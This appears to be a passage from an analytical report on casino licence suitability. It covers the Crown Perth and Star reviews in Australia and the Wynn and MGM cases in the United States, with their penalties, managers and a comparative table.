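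The regulator found that the company had replaced much of its leadership, set up adequate systems to detect financial crime and given its local board more independence. But Crown had not finished the work, and the recommendation applied only "insofar as" the company kept up its current standards. The regulator explained its caution with a distinction, borrowed from an inquiry into Star, between a company's formal culture (its policies and systems) and its informal culture (how employees think and act). It was satisfied that Crown Perth had the formal culture, but expected the informal culture to take years longer than Steel's term.

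Some of the most important protections for gamblers had not started when the regulator made its recommendation. A maximum bet of A$10 on machines on the main gaming floor had applied since July 2023. The rest were due later:

- From 1 December 2025, nobody could play a machine without a card issued to them personally. Crown had to stop a player who reached a weekly loss limit, set at A$300 unless the player changed it under rules that the regulator had yet to finish.
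- From the same date, Crown had to use "all reasonable endeavours" to stop people playing for more than 12 hours a day or 28 hours a week, and to make them take a 15-minute break after three hours.
- From 1 December 2026, reasonable endeavours would no longer be enough, and Crown had to prevent play beyond those times.

The regulator had seen evidence that Crown was on schedule and so could plan, but none of how Crown would behave once the limits started to cost it money. Victoria's regulator had at least seen the card system there working for three months before deciding, and the breaches it later punished suggest that even this was too short. The limits are also fairly generous, since a person could still spend 12 hours a day at the machines.

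Steel joined the regulator on 1 August 2025. Colin Murphy, one of the three royal commissioners, had been a member since at least November 2022 (Gaming and Wagering Commission, 2022) and took part in the decision on Crown's suitability. These appointments gave the regulator people who knew the company well and had no history of friendship with its staff. But Steel now supervises a company whose recovery he had vouched for, and he may be slower to notice if that judgement was wrong. The regulator handled a conflict of interest involving its deputy chair, Katie Hodson-Thomas, better than it had handled Connolly's. She withdrew from part of the assessment, and the published report recorded this.

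The larger reform is less advanced. In March 2022 Buti said work had started on a modern law to replace the Casino Control Act 1984, and a year later the government promised further changes to gambling law. But in June 2025 the regulator was still judging Crown under the 1984 Act, as amended, and still working with the same department. Steel's oversight had already ended, but the regulator had not yet built its planned in-house team to monitor the casino.

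## Star in Sydney and Queensland: a second finding of unfitness

Crown persuaded Victoria in 2024 and Western Australia in 2025 that it had become suitable again. Star, which runs casinos in Sydney, Brisbane and the Gold Coast, has not done the same. In 2022 Adam Bell, a senior barrister, found the company unsuitable to run its Sydney casino. He reached the same conclusion in 2024, although Star by then had new leaders and had spent nearly two years under a manager appointed by the regulator. As of late 2026 the Sydney licence is still suspended, but the casino remains open.

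### Bell's first review

The New South Wales regulator announced the review of Star in September 2021, seven months after Bergin reported on Crown. Bell held 46 days of hearings between March and June 2022, according to the NSW Independent Casino Commission's *2022 Bell Review of The Star*. Crown had argued in its defence to Bergin that Star dealt with the same junket operators. This was true, and Star had also disguised gambling payments, as Crown had in Melbourne.

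China Union Pay did not allow people to gamble with its bank cards. Star let customers use them anyway, at on-site terminals run by its bank, National Australia Bank (NAB), and then credited the money to their gambling accounts. These transactions exceeded A$900 million between 2013 and 2019, according to *Federal Court finds two Star Entertainment senior executives breached duties*, by the federal companies regulator, ASIC. Finkelstein estimated that Crown's version of the scheme involved at most A$160 million.

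When China Union Pay became suspicious in 2019, NAB asked Star what the payments were for. Paulinka Dudek, Star's assistant treasurer, replied that customers were paying for hotel services. She admitted at the hearings that this had misled the bank (InterGame's *Casino operator admits misleading bank*). The money could take two business days to reach Star, so Star set up a cheque-cashing facility that the regulator had not approved, although the law forbade casinos to give credit (GGB News' *Bell Report Says Star is Unsuitable for NSW License*). Bell called the card arrangement an "inherently deceptive process".

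Star also gave Suncity, the junket business that Bergin had investigated at Crown, a private room called Salon 95. By March 2018 Suncity was running a service desk there that some people called the "Suncity cage", after the counter where a casino exchanges cash and chips. Mr Aloi, a Star witness, said he first learned of the name from an email and was worried because a third party was running the desk, according to a transcript in the NSW Independent Casino Commission's *Review of The Star* (2022). Star's compliance manager, Graeme Stevens, admitted misleading the regulator about the room, Focus Gaming News reported. Star had a lot to lose by confronting Suncity, whose turnover at the casino rose from about A$2.1 billion in the 2017 financial year to A$5.9 billion in 2019.

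Bell reported on 31 August 2022 that Star was unsuitable and made 30 recommendations. He described "a culture which condoned unethical conduct, prioritised business goals over compliance objectives", took risks and discouraged bad news. He repeated this description when he examined the company again in *Inquiry into The Star Pty Ltd* (Bell, 2024).

### Gotterson's review in Queensland

Robert Gotterson, a former judge, reported on Star's Queensland casinos a month after Bell. He found that Star had hidden Chinese gamblers' card payments from the authorities and had lured problem gamblers from other states, according to GGRAsia's *Star Ent unsuitable to be casino licensee says Queensland* (2022). He called its conduct "inconsistent" with the state's casino law but made no recommendation on suitability. The Attorney-General, Shannon Fentiman, then judged Star unsuitable (InDaily Queensland's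 *Star found unsuitable to hold casino licences* (2022)).

Gotterson did not think the evidence justified a fundamental change to the structure of Queensland's regulator. But he objected to the state's agreement with Star over Queen's Wharf, a casino development in Brisbane, because it restricted regulation and contained compensation clauses like those Victoria had given Crown. He thought the state should be free to impose controls on casinos without paying for them, and the Queensland Government (2022) agreed. Gotterson went further than Finkelstein, who would have left Crown some of its compensation rights.

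In December 2022 Queensland fined Star A$100 million, appointed a special manager and ordered a deferred 90-day suspension of the Gold Coast licence (Capital Brief's *The Star Gold Coast licence suspension extended by a year*).

### A suspended licence and an open casino

The NSW Independent Casino Commission, the dedicated regulator that Bergin had recommended, was only weeks old when it received Bell's findings. On 17 October 2022 it suspended Star's Sydney licence indefinitely, fined the company A$100 million and appointed Nicholas Weeks as manager of the casino for 90 days. Queensland later appointed him as its special manager too.

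Gambling continued without a break. Star's executives went on running the business, employing the staff and writing the plan for reform, while Weeks supervised them and reported to the commission. New South Wales left the company in place, which avoided the problems Finkelstein had seen in suspending Crown and made the arrangement work much like Victoria's Special Manager.

The important difference was that Crown Melbourne faced automatic cancellation after a fixed period unless the regulator was clearly satisfied with it, while Star faced no such deadline. The authorities have repeatedly extended Weeks's original 90-day term, which now runs to June 2027.

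### What Bell found the second time

In February 2024 the commission asked Bell to return. It had told Star's directors the previous December that it no longer trusted the chief executive, Robbie Cooke, to carry out the reforms. Bell had to assess Star's conduct since his first report, and the evidence included misconduct in the systems Star had introduced to prevent it.

Bell had recommended rules to stop people gambling for too long. From July 2023 Star could not let anyone play a gaming machine for more than three hours without a 15-minute break, and its Guest Support Officers had to speak to customers who reached three hours. On 18 January 2024 two state inspectors noticed a customer who had been playing for 3 hours and 41 minutes. Nobody had approached the customer, but Star's records described a conversation at three hours.

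Security footage showed that the same officer had falsely recorded speaking to seven other customers on that shift. Star's investigators then found six more officers who had falsified records. Nobody can say how long this had gone on, because Star kept its footage for only three months. Bell thought the false entries were worse than the missed checks alone, since a colleague who read that someone had already spoken to a gambler would be unlikely to step in.

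Two other failures were less dishonest but still serious:

- In September 2023 Star told state officials that it had completed its extra checks on 32,205 customers, including checks on where their wealth came from. It had skipped the wealth checks for up to 25,000 of them. Bell accepted that Star had not meant to mislead anyone, because it had been discussing a different process with Weeks and the commission for months. But the commission had said it was not satisfied with that process, and Star went ahead without its approval or independent legal advice.
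- For nearly seven weeks in 2023, a faulty machine paid out on vouchers and then handed some of them back, so people could cash them again. Forty-three customers received A$3.2 million that they were not owed. Staff failed to spot errors in the balances and to investigate them properly.

### "Prepping for war"

The most damaging evidence concerned the chairman, David Foster, and Cooke. In April 2023 Foster sent Cooke a text message that read "Abolish NICC", the commission's initials. Bell accepted Foster's explanation that he wanted the government to create a regulator for all gambling venues, but the later messages were harder to excuse.

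In late 2023 the commission sent Star two reports by Weeks, the second of which described a growing lack of candour. Star replied in January 2024 with annotations in green text, some of it bold and underlined, that dismissed his observations as "superficial" and "incorrect". Outside lawyers had commented that the tone could be less strident, but the non-executive directors other than Foster did not see that advice. Most of the senior executives had no part in the reply, although they knew the business best. Star rejected Weeks's suggestion that it was trying "to do more with less", although a review it had commissioned had already identified this as one of its unspoken values.

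On 31 January Foster learned that Weeks, the commission and some lawyers were due to meet, and told Cooke that they were "prepping for war". The next day he sent Cooke the clause setting out when Weeks would lose his legal indemnity. The day after, he suggested, as "another angle", a class action by shareholders against Weeks or the commission, and Cooke promised to raise it with the company's lawyers. Both men later told Bell that the idea was "bizarre". On 20 February Star announced that it would do "all in its power" to cooperate with the commission and its manager.

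The messages matter because they contradict the public statement. Foster and Cooke never sued anyone, and a company may disagree with its regulator, as Bell said. But a regulator that relies on a licensee's candour needs the licensee's public and private positions to be roughly the same, and Bell concluded that the commission could not count on this with Star.

Cooke resigned in March 2024 and emailed all of Star's roughly 8,000 employees a statement that partly attributed his departure to the commission's complaints about his team and his pace. Foster and another director, Anne Ward, had signed the agreement that gave him the right to send it. Foster lost the chair in April and left the board in June.

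### Why new leaders had not been enough

Finkelstein had argued that honest new directors cannot fix a company whose systems tolerate wrongdoing. Star is stronger evidence for this than Crown, because its new leaders added a new problem, hostility to the regulator. Bell found that this hostility had become a "new shadow value" in the second half of 2023 and had spread from the head office to the casino floors. Employees came to think that outsiders were forcing changes on them, because senior leaders had not explained that the changes were meant to keep criminals out.

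Much of the old structure had also survived. The Sydney casino's own board met once in 2023, while the parent company's board and committees met more than 120 times. The Sydney chief executive's job was vacant for ten months. In 2022 Bell had considered recommending an independent majority on the Sydney board but chose a compliance committee instead, and he admitted that this had not achieved what he wanted.

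By May 2022, Star's lawyers had drafted a declaration asking executives about their part in the earlier misconduct, but Star did not ask its long-serving senior executives to sign one until March 2024. Most said they had known nothing. One disclosed that he had known about some matters relating to the China Union Pay cards, and Bell made no finding against him.

Star's reform plan had 638 milestones, and Star was supposed to have completed 204 of them by early March 2024. When the hearings began in April, Weeks had received the paperwork for just over 100. Two experts told Bell that lasting cultural change takes three to five years, but the plan allowed two. Bell thought the tight deadlines might lead people to tick off tasks without solving the problems behind them.

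Bell found improvements, mostly in risk management and in the number of people working on financial crime. But he and every director agreed that Star was not yet suitable.

Star's lawyers nevertheless argued that it was suitable on condition that a manager or monitor stayed. Bell rejected this because suitability means that the regulator can trust a company to run a casino, and it cannot yet trust a company that needs a manager or monitor. His reasoning is stricter than that of the Victorian regulator, which cleared Crown Melbourne in March 2024 with three years of reform still to finish. But Crown was about to operate without a Special Manager, which Star's directors agreed their company could not do.

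### Running out of money

Star's finances worsened throughout this period, which slowed its reforms. It cut about 500 jobs in April 2023. Cooke explained that the company had left the Sydney chief executive's job empty for part of those ten months because its position was deteriorating so fast that it could not in good conscience persuade anyone to take the job. The casino's most senior safer gambling employee resigned on the day Bell's hearings opened, partly because he felt he lacked the resources to do his job.

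In the year to June 2025 Star lost A$471.5 million and its revenue fell by 29 per cent to A$1.18 billion. It blamed regulatory reforms, the cost of fixing its problems, a loss of market share and the closure of its old Brisbane casino (The Nightly's *NSW regulator extends suspension of Star's Sydney casino licence*). In April 2025 a A$300 million package led by the American casino company Bally's saved it from administration, a form of insolvency. Its share price fell by about 97 per cent, from A$3.80 in September 2021 to 13 cents in October 2026, according to Xinhua's *Australian casino giant hit with 183 million USD fine* (2026).

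The commission approved Bally's next step as a major shareholder in November 2025, about seven months after the rescue (NSW Independent Casino Commission, *News and media releases*). In principle, a regulator decides whether a new owner is suitable before it gains influence. But when the company would collapse without the new owner's money, refusing approval risks closure, so the regulator has much less freedom to refuse.

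### The AUSTRAC penalty

AUSTRAC had sued Star in 2022 and asked the Federal Court for a penalty of A$400 million. Star warned that a penalty above A$100 million would send it into liquidation (The Queenslander, *Judge to set fate of casino giant after $400m lawsuit*, 2026). On 28 October 2026 Justice Cameron Moore ordered Star to pay A$260 million. He said the company had "put profit over compliance" by encouraging customers despite warnings to its senior managers that those customers were probably involved in organised crime. *Star penalty marks first contested AML/CTF issue* (Neilson, 2026) reports that Moore was reluctant to go higher because of the earlier fines and the licence suspensions. He let Star pay in four instalments ending in May 2028.

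It is odd to count the suspensions as punishment, since gambling continued during the Sydney suspension and the Gold Coast one has never started. They may still have cost Star a good deal, through the expense of the managers and damage to its standing with lenders.

Star accepted the penalty and said it was still a going concern (Tupikova (2026), in *The Star Accepts AUSTRAC Penalty and Engages Lender WhiteHawk*). By 26 November it had paid the first A$65 million, and WhiteHawk had extended a review of its loan into June 2027 (Mitic (2026), in *The Star Pays AU$65M as WhiteHawk Extends Loan Review*). Star's warning has therefore been too pessimistic so far, much as Finkelstein thought Crown's predictions of disaster were. But Star still owes A$195 million, and WhiteHawk has not finished its review.

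| Date | Penalty on Star | Imposed by |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | A$100 million | NSW Independent Casino Commission |
| December 2022 | A$100 million | Queensland |
| June 2026 | A$10 million, plus A$5 million set aside for repairs | NSW Independent Casino Commission |
| October 2026 | A$260 million | Federal Court |

These penalties come to A$470 million, which is more than half as much again as the rescue package.

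### The case against the directors

In December 2022 ASIC sued 11 current and former directors and executives for breaching their duties. Two executives admitted breaches, and in 2025 the court fined one A$180,000 and barred them from managing companies for 18 months, and fined the other A$60,000 and barred them for nine months. In March 2026 Justice Michael Lee found against Matthias Bekier, the former chief executive, for not dealing properly with a report by the accounting firm KPMG on weak money laundering controls, or with the risks from Suncity even after he knew of the media allegations about its dealings with Crown. Lee also found against Paula Martin, the former head of legal and risk, for helping to mislead NAB and not telling the board what she knew about Suncity.

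Former Star executive Mathias Bekier received a A$700,000 fine and a six-year ban, and Paula Martin received a A$400,000 fine and a seven-year ban (ASIC's *Former Star Entertainment executives Mathias Bekier and Paula Martin disqualified*). Both appealed in July 2026. ASIC had wanted a larger fine for Bekier, but the judge reduced it because of an earlier lenient deal, presumably with the executives who had admitted breaches (Michael West Media's *Ex-Star boss fined $700k for ignoring criminal risks* (2026)).

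The judge dismissed the case against all seven former non-executive directors, and ASIC did not appeal. Bell had found that the board at the time had little idea what went on in the company. In a suitability inquiry, that ignorance counts against the company, because a casino needs a board that finds out what is going on. In a claim against individual directors, it can be a defence if their executives kept them uninformed. A suitability test can therefore penalise a failure for which no director is personally liable. The penalties fall on the company, though, and by 2026 Star had new managers and a new major investor.

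### Punishing a company that may not survive it

Fines were a problem for Star's regulators because a casino company must be financially sound to be suitable, and every fine weakened Star's finances. In March 2025 the commission acknowledged "steady improvements" but gave Star's uncertain finances as a reason to keep the suspension, according to Reuters' *Star Entertainment's Sydney casino licence suspension extended till September* (2025). Six months later the Queensland Government (2025) reported that the same uncertainty had slowed Star's reforms. Suspension probably also makes it harder for a company to borrow, which weakens its finances further.

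If courts reduced penalties for companies in financial trouble, a casino operator could run down its finances, break the law and then plead that it could not pay. The court set a large penalty and spread the payments over 18 months, which seems a reasonable compromise because Star still owes the full amount.

In June 2026 the commission tried another method, fining Star A$10 million for thousands of breaches and also requiring it to put A$5 million into a fund for better financial crime technology (NSW Independent Casino Commission, *NICC issues The Star Sydney $10 million in fines and enforceable undertaking*). The A$5 million still costs the company, but it pays for reform that a fine would make harder to afford.

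The change of ownership may have punished Star's old shareholders more than any fine. They lost almost everything, while the casino stayed open and its staff kept their jobs. This supports Finkelstein's view that somebody will always want a casino, although the buyer came only when the shares were very cheap. The October 2026 penalty then fell largely on new investors who had no part in the misconduct. The unfairness to them is limited, since AUSTRAC's case was public when Bally's bought in and the price presumably reflected it.

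### Did the regulator flinch?

The commission has never cancelled the licence. Its best opportunity to do so came in July 2024, when it had two reports against Star and every director had conceded that the company was unsuitable. Cancelling the licence would have put at risk almost 2,900 jobs in Sydney and perhaps the whole group, including the Queensland casinos.

The commission acted firmly on other matters. It withdrew its support from a chief executive, who then left, and it has not accepted the passage of time as sufficient reason to restore the licence. In early September 2026 its chief commissioner, Philip Crawford, told a parliamentary committee that he was satisfied with the new management and wanted to reinstate the licence (Tupikova, 2026, *Star Sydney Could Have Its Licence Back Within Weeks, the Regulator Says*). Three weeks later the commission instead extended the suspension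 into 2027, citing ongoing concerns (Evans, 2026, *Star Entertainment's Sydney casino licence suspension extended until 2027*), and Star's shares fell by more than 10 per cent.

The breaches that led to the June 2026 fines are the best reason to doubt the arrangement, because having a manager inside the casino did not prevent them. They included failures in Star's financial crime controls that lasted until September 2025, almost three years after Weeks took up his post. Some customers had gambled for more than 36 hours without stopping. Star reported some of the breaches itself, and the new technology and management may since have fixed these problems, as Crawford believes.

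The main mistake was probably to suspend the licence without saying what would happen if Star failed to reform. Victoria's regulator had a plan ready in case Crown failed, so its threat of cancellation was believable. A similar plan for Star would have been riskier, because Star was losing money and had no backer like Blackstone when Bell began his second inquiry. But the commission had almost two years between the reports to look for another operator, and the possibility of replacement might have made Foster and Cooke more careful.

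Queensland's threat is weaker still. The state ordered a 90-day suspension of the Gold Coast licence in 2022, but the suspension is now due to begin on 31 March 2027 unless the government defers it again (Evans (2026), in *The Star Gold Coast casino licence suspension extended again to March 2027*).

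## Wynn in Massachusetts and MGM in New Jersey: American regulators apply the test

Australian regulators and inquiries found Crown and Star unsuitable but let their existing casinos stay open. The Massachusetts Gaming Commission (2019) was more lenient with Wynn Resorts, whose executives had also kept serious matters from regulators. It ruled that the company was still suitable, fined it US$35 million and let it open a new casino near Boston. Ten years earlier, New Jersey's investigators had been much stricter with MGM because of its partner in Macau.

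### Investigators, commissioners and qualifiers

In the main American casino states, one set of officials investigates a company and another rules on its licence. New Jersey's Division of Gaming Enforcement investigates, and its Casino Control Commission decides. Nevada has a full-time Gaming Control Board that investigates and makes recommendations, and a part-time Gaming Commission with the final say. A comparison by the Royal Commission into the Casino Operator and Licence explains that Massachusetts has a single commission, but a separate bureau inside it gathers the evidence with the help of state police officers. In Perth, by contrast, the same few people had held senior posts on both sides.

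Applicants pay for their own investigation and must prove that they are suitable. In Massachusetts the standard of proof is "clear and convincing evidence", which Bergin later recommended for New South Wales. Refusing to cooperate with the Massachusetts commission or making false statements to it is a crime punishable by up to five years in prison or a fine of up to US$25,000.

New Jersey law also bars a company from holding a casino licence unless each of its officers, directors and controlling owners qualifies individually, and senior employees need their own licences. At one meeting recorded by the State of New Jersey, the commissioners had eight applications for these "key employee" licences. Their staff recommended granting six together because the Division had already reviewed them, and the commissioners considered the other two separately.

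In an early case, *In re Boardwalk Regency Corp. Casino License*, the commission used this power beyond New Jersey. It found that Boardwalk Regency Corporation, part of the Caesars group, would have qualified for a licence but for two brothers with extensive interests in it, Clifford and Stuart Perlman. It also ordered the brothers to separate themselves from Caesars companies outside the state. A majority of the judges upheld the order on appeal. One judge, dissenting in part, wanted the commission to establish first whether the brothers could control the Atlantic City company from their posts elsewhere.

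Massachusetts calls such people "qualifiers". It vets them but does not license them separately, because their suitability is part of the company's. The commission's lawyer explained in the Massachusetts Gaming Commission's *Public Hearing* (2018) that an unsuitable qualifier may not keep an interest in the licence, and that the company must have a way to force that person to sell. The regulator can therefore remove an owner without closing the casino. Victoria had no comparable way to make James Packer sell his shares in Crown, and Finkelstein had to ask for a new law.

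### What Wynn's executives kept quiet

Wynn Resorts passed this vetting in 2013 and later won the only casino licence for the Boston area. An outside law firm and a state police detective worked on the investigation but did not learn that in 2005 Steve Wynn, the company's founder, had paid US$7.5 million to a woman who said he had forced her to have sex with him. Wynn has denied harassing anyone, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Wynn Resorts fined $35M in Massachusetts*. The woman had never filed a lawsuit, so there were no court records to find, and the company followed its lawyers' advice not to mention the payment.

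*The Wall Street Journal* published the allegations on 26 January 2018, and within two weeks Wynn had left his posts as chairman and chief executive. The bureau then investigated for about a year and confirmed that more than two dozen women had allegedly suffered some form of sexual misconduct by him. Wynn had reached settlements with at least five former employees, for between US$9,000 and US$7.5 million. Some executives had known of allegations and done nothing, and others had worked to cover them up. The company did not contest the facts. According to New England Public Media (2019), the bureau wrote that the secrecy had made it "exceedingly difficult, if not impossible" for regulators to learn of the allegations by their usual methods.

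Massachusetts had most of the powers that Victoria's regulator lacked, but it still learned of the allegations against Steve Wynn from a newspaper. Regulators traditionally investigate an applicant's finances, criminal history and any ties to organised crime. These checks do not reveal a private settlement with an employee, so the regulator depends on the company to disclose it. Placing the burden of proof on the applicant does not help much, because the applicant can meet a high standard by leaving out the evidence against it.

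### Why a departed founder saved the licence

The commissioners held a three-day hearing in April 2019 and announced their decision on the last day of the month. They found "numerous violations" of the law, mostly failures to investigate allegations and to tell the commission about them. At a press conference the next day, a reporter asked why they had not taken the licence away. Enrique Zuniga, one of the five commissioners, answered that many of the people implicated had left the company and that it had adopted new procedures, which the commission would verify (Massachusetts Gaming Commission, 2019). Most of the old board had left too. The commission had already removed Wynn as a qualifier after accepting that the company no longer had ties to him, according to GGB News' *Massachusetts removes Wynn's name from license*.

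The departures mattered so much because Massachusetts, like Bergin, judges a company by its leaders. In 2018 the commission had based this view on Merrimack College v KPMG, in which the court measured an organisation's moral responsibility by the conduct of its senior managers, directors and controlling shareholders. Bergin cited the same reasoning in her report for the State of NSW, on condition that the wrongdoers kept no meaningful influence. Wynn Resorts met that condition more easily than Crown, because Packer still owned more than a third of Crown when Bergin reported.

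Finkelstein's objection to Bergin therefore also applies to Massachusetts. He cited research showing that a company's structures and decision-making procedures can produce groupthink and secrecy about misconduct. The Massachusetts commissioners' findings fit his account better than their own theory. They wrote of "repeated systemic failures" and a "pervasive culture of non-disclosure", which might well outlast the founder, and they blamed the culture of a "founder-led organization" for leaving the most vulnerable people at grave risk.

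The commissioners added conditions rather than relying on the departures alone. They chose an independent monitor, paid by the company, to review all its new policies, and required the company to keep the chair and chief executive roles separate for the 15 years of the licence. They also ordered it to report at once any complaint filed against a qualifier in a court or tribunal. This condition would not have caught the US$7.5 million settlement, because nobody had filed a complaint. The company's general duty to report matters affecting its suitability would have covered the settlement, but the company had not disclosed the payment for years.

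The fine had a different purpose from the monitor. Banker & Tradesman quoted the commissioners as writing that the company's "laudable efforts do not erase the past failures" and that they had to consider punishment and deterrence. This sensibly separates whether the company is fit now from what it should pay for what it did, two questions that decisions on suitability tend to mix up. But the English judges whom Finkelstein relied on thought that cancelling a licence could encourage other operators to observe the law, and a fine has to be large to have the same effect. This fine was about 1.3 per cent of the US$2.6 billion cost of the resort, or about four months of the revenue that the state's House of Representatives expected from it in the next year.

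### The burden of proof and a nearly finished casino

In January 2018 Karen Wells, the head of the investigations bureau, reminded the commissioners that a licensee must prove its suitability for as long as it holds the licence. Yet the commissioners wrote in their 2019 decision that the evidence did not reach the level needed "to disturb the previous suitability determinations". That wording puts the burden on whoever wants to remove the licence. When the evidence is mixed, a company would pass under that standard but fail if it had to prove its suitability.

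Another commissioner, O'Brien, pointed out that a licence holder has a right to due process before the state can take the licence away, but that right does not settle who must prove what at a hearing. The earlier determination also deserved little weight, because the company had withheld the settlement from the people who made that determination. The commissioners may have thought that the reformed company had met its burden anyway, since they found that its changes showed a new commitment to its employees. Victoria later avoided the ambiguity by making cancellation the default for Crown.

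The state also had about 5,000 jobs at stake. The building was more than 90 per cent complete and due to open in less than two months. On the day of the decision the Speaker of the House said it was "very important" that the casino open as scheduled. Zuniga acknowledged that the opening date had hung over the process but said the commissioners had not compromised. That may be true, but when a state lets a company keep building during an investigation, it has more to lose by refusing every month.

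New South Wales faced a similar choice less than two years later and kept gambling out of Crown's finished Sydney casino. Two differences make Massachusetts look less timid. Bergin had found that criminals were probably laundering money through Crown, a central concern of casino law, and several of the directors she criticised were still in place. Even so, regulators seem less patient with newcomers than with licensees, and a proposed operator is easier to turn away because it has no staff to lay off. Massachusetts investigators had earlier found Caesars unsuitable as the proposed operator of a different casino, according to Souter in *Caesars Massachusetts Management Company, LLC v. Crosby*.

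### The chief executive who stayed

Matt Maddox, who had worked with Wynn since the company's founding in 2002 and succeeded him as chief executive, was the hardest case. CommonWealth Beacon's *Deeply troubled gaming commission allows Wynn to open casino* describes what the commissioners held against him:

- He knew that spa employees had complained of Wynn's sexual behaviour during massages but did not confront him or investigate.
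- He accepted an explanation that a US$700,000 settlement was help for a former employee on hard times.
- He considered finding another job in the company for Kim Sinatra, its top lawyer, after it had become clear that she had helped cover up some of the allegations. The company instead paid her nearly US$10 million to leave, and she later refused to testify despite a subpoena.

The commissioners split over whether Maddox was suitable. A majority decided that his failings had more to do with competence than with honesty or character, fined him US$500,000 and required the board to hire an executive coach for him.

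The distinction is hard to reconcile with the law. The Massachusetts statute, like Victoria's, requires the regulator to consider business ability when it assesses suitability. A chief executive who does not look into complaints against his boss arguably falls short in both ability and character. The majority's decision makes more sense as a judgement about remedies, because coaching can teach an executive to run a complaints process but is less likely to make him honest.

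Even so, Massachusetts acted against an individual faster than Australia did. It fined Maddox 15 months after the first news report, in the same decision that settled the company's case. ASIC's case against Star's former chief executive, Matthias Bekier, took more than three years to reach a ruling.

### MGM's partner in Macau

MGM ran its Macau business with Pansy Ho, a daughter of Stanley Ho, the casino magnate whom Crown promised to keep out of its Sydney licence. In 2009 New Jersey's investigators judged her unsuitable because of her father's alleged links to organised crime, though Nevada's regulators accepted her on the same facts. Rather than drop her, MGM put its stake in an Atlantic City casino into a trust.

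As in the Perlman case, the concern was an association. New Jersey examined a business partner on the other side of the world, although the Atlantic City casino itself was not accused of anything. Under casino law, regulators consider whether a licensee has business ties to people of bad repute, and because an applicant must prove its fitness, any doubt that nobody can resolve counts against it. This can seem unfair to Ho, since the concern was about her father, who had not been convicted of a crime. A regulator that wanted proof of wrongdoing by Ho herself would have had much less reason to object.

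Nevada's looser style of regulation may explain part of the difference. The state's interests probably mattered too, since MGM has its headquarters in Las Vegas and a finding against Ho would have forced a major local employer to choose between Nevada and Macau. New Jersey had less to lose than Nevada did. MGM's choice also shows that one strict regulator has limited power. New Jersey could push the company out of direct ownership in Atlantic City, but it could not make MGM end the partnership, because Macau was worth more to the company than the New Jersey licence.

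Massachusetts later licensed MGM for a casino in Springfield. The Massachusetts Gaming Commission's *Blue Tarp reDevelopment Background Investigation* also covered MGM's partners. It noted, for example, that the investment company Dubai World had a seat on MGM's board and an equal share in one of its Las Vegas projects.

### When regulators compete

Wynn Resorts also had to answer to more than one regulator. Nevada fined it US$20 million in February 2019, the largest fine any American gaming regulator had imposed until then, according to IAGR's *Record Fine Imposed on Wynn Resorts by Massachusetts Regulator* (2019). Two months later Massachusetts fined it US$35 million for what New England Public Media (2019) called essentially the same violations. The Massachusetts commissioners said only that the amount reflected the scope of the violations and the need to deter, but after Nevada's decision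 a smaller fine would have looked weak.

Competition between regulators therefore helped MGM and hurt Wynn Resorts. MGM could keep its partner because a more lenient state had accepted her, while Wynn Resorts paid more because a second state was judging it after the first. This was probably because the Massachusetts licence was worth more to Wynn Resorts than the New Jersey licence was to MGM. Wynn Resorts had spent most of US$2.6 billion on a building in Massachusetts and held the only licence for the Boston area, so it could not easily leave, whereas MGM could do without Atlantic City.

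## What the casino cases have in common and where they differ

The table below covers seven cases but only four companies, and three of the cases are Crown casinos with the same parent. The time to renewed suitability runs from the report that found the company unsuitable to the regulator's decision that it was suitable again or, in Perth, to the regulator's advice to the minister. The Gaming and Wagering Commission dates the Sydney decision to 23 April 2024, six weeks after the Victorian regulator cleared Crown Melbourne.

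| Case | Who exposed the problem | Regulator's earlier position | Finding | Remedy | Time to renewed suitability | Licence lost? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crown Sydney | Journalists, then Bergin | Approved Crown in 2014 | Unsuitable (2021) | No gambling until 2022 | 3 years 3 months | No |
| Crown Melbourne | Journalists, a shareholders' lawsuit, Bergin and Finkelstein | Found Crown suitable in 2018 | Unsuitable (2021) | Special Manager, with automatic cancellation unless cleared | 2 years 5 months | No |
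| Crown Perth | Journalists, Bergin, then a royal commission | Chose not to investigate money laundering | Unsuitable (2022) | Independent Monitor | 3 years 4 months | No |
| Star Sydney | Bell; later also state inspectors and the manager | Left the vetting of junkets to the casino | Unsuitable (2022 and 2024) | Suspension, with the casino open under a manager | Not yet, after more than four years | No |
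| Star Queensland | Bell and Gotterson | No independent regulator | Unsuitable (2022) | Special manager and a suspension that has never started | Not yet, after about four years | No |
| Wynn, Massachusetts | *The Wall Street Journal* | Found Wynn Resorts suitable in 2013 | Suitable, despite violations (2019) | Fine and monitor | Not applicable | No |
| MGM, New Jersey | The state's investigators | MGM part-owned a licensed casino | Business partner unsuitable (2009) | MGM put its stake into a trust | Not applicable | No, but MGM gave up direct ownership |

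### Who found the problems

In most of these cases the regulator learned of the worst conduct from somebody else. Journalists published the allegations, a former employee went on television, a class action turned up documents, and inquiries with compulsory powers uncovered the rest. There were two exceptions. New Jersey's investigators objected to a business partner whose family connections were already well known. At Star, some of the evidence for Bell's second report came from inspectors on the casino floor and a manager already inside the company.

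Routine reviews did badly. Finkelstein's *The Report* (2021) lists six reviews of the Melbourne casino between 1997 and 2018, and the operator kept its licence after every one. Most of the misconduct he documented dates from 2011 or later, so the first four reviews may have been right, but those of 2013 and 2018 were wrong.

Victoria's regulator was checking Crown against procedures that it had not kept up to date. It hired an outside lawyer to look into claims made by the television programme *Four Corners*. According to VGCCC's *Investigation by external counsel into issues raised in the Four Corners programme*, the regulator had no formal process for reviewing the casino's internal control statements until very recently, and some were out of date. The lawyer suggested reviewing the statements about every two years and auditing junkets in more detail.

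Some officials lost their jobs over the scandals before any company lost its licence. Catherine Myers, who had run the Victorian regulator for almost eight years, left the job a month after Finkelstein's report, according to the news site Crikey. New South Wales and Victoria replaced their regulators, but Queensland did not create an independent one.

### Too important to close

No state closed an operating casino. The harshest restriction was on Crown Sydney, whose casino had not yet opened, and New Jersey's strictness did the state little harm because the Atlantic City casino stayed open without MGM as a direct owner.

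Star's case shows how a threat to close a casino loses force. In September 2022 Philip Crawford, the chief commissioner in New South Wales, said the commission would not hesitate to close Star if it could not justify keeping its licence, according to InDaily's *Two Sydney casinos now run by companies unfit* (2022). Two years later, after Bell had found the company unsuitable again, the commission fined it another A$15 million and extended both the suspension and the manager's term. AAP reported that the aim was to protect jobs, and quoted Crawford as saying, "If Sydney Star fails, The Star group will fail". He was probably right, but Star's executives could work this out too, and a company has less reason to fear its regulator when it knows the regulator wants to prevent its collapse.

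Governments also had reasons to want these casinos. Victoria had sold Crown a longer licence, and Massachusetts was about to gain thousands of jobs. Crikey pointed out that the Barangaroo casino began with an unsolicited bid from James Packer to the New South Wales government. A state that has encouraged a project is poorly placed to judge later whether its owner deserves the licence.

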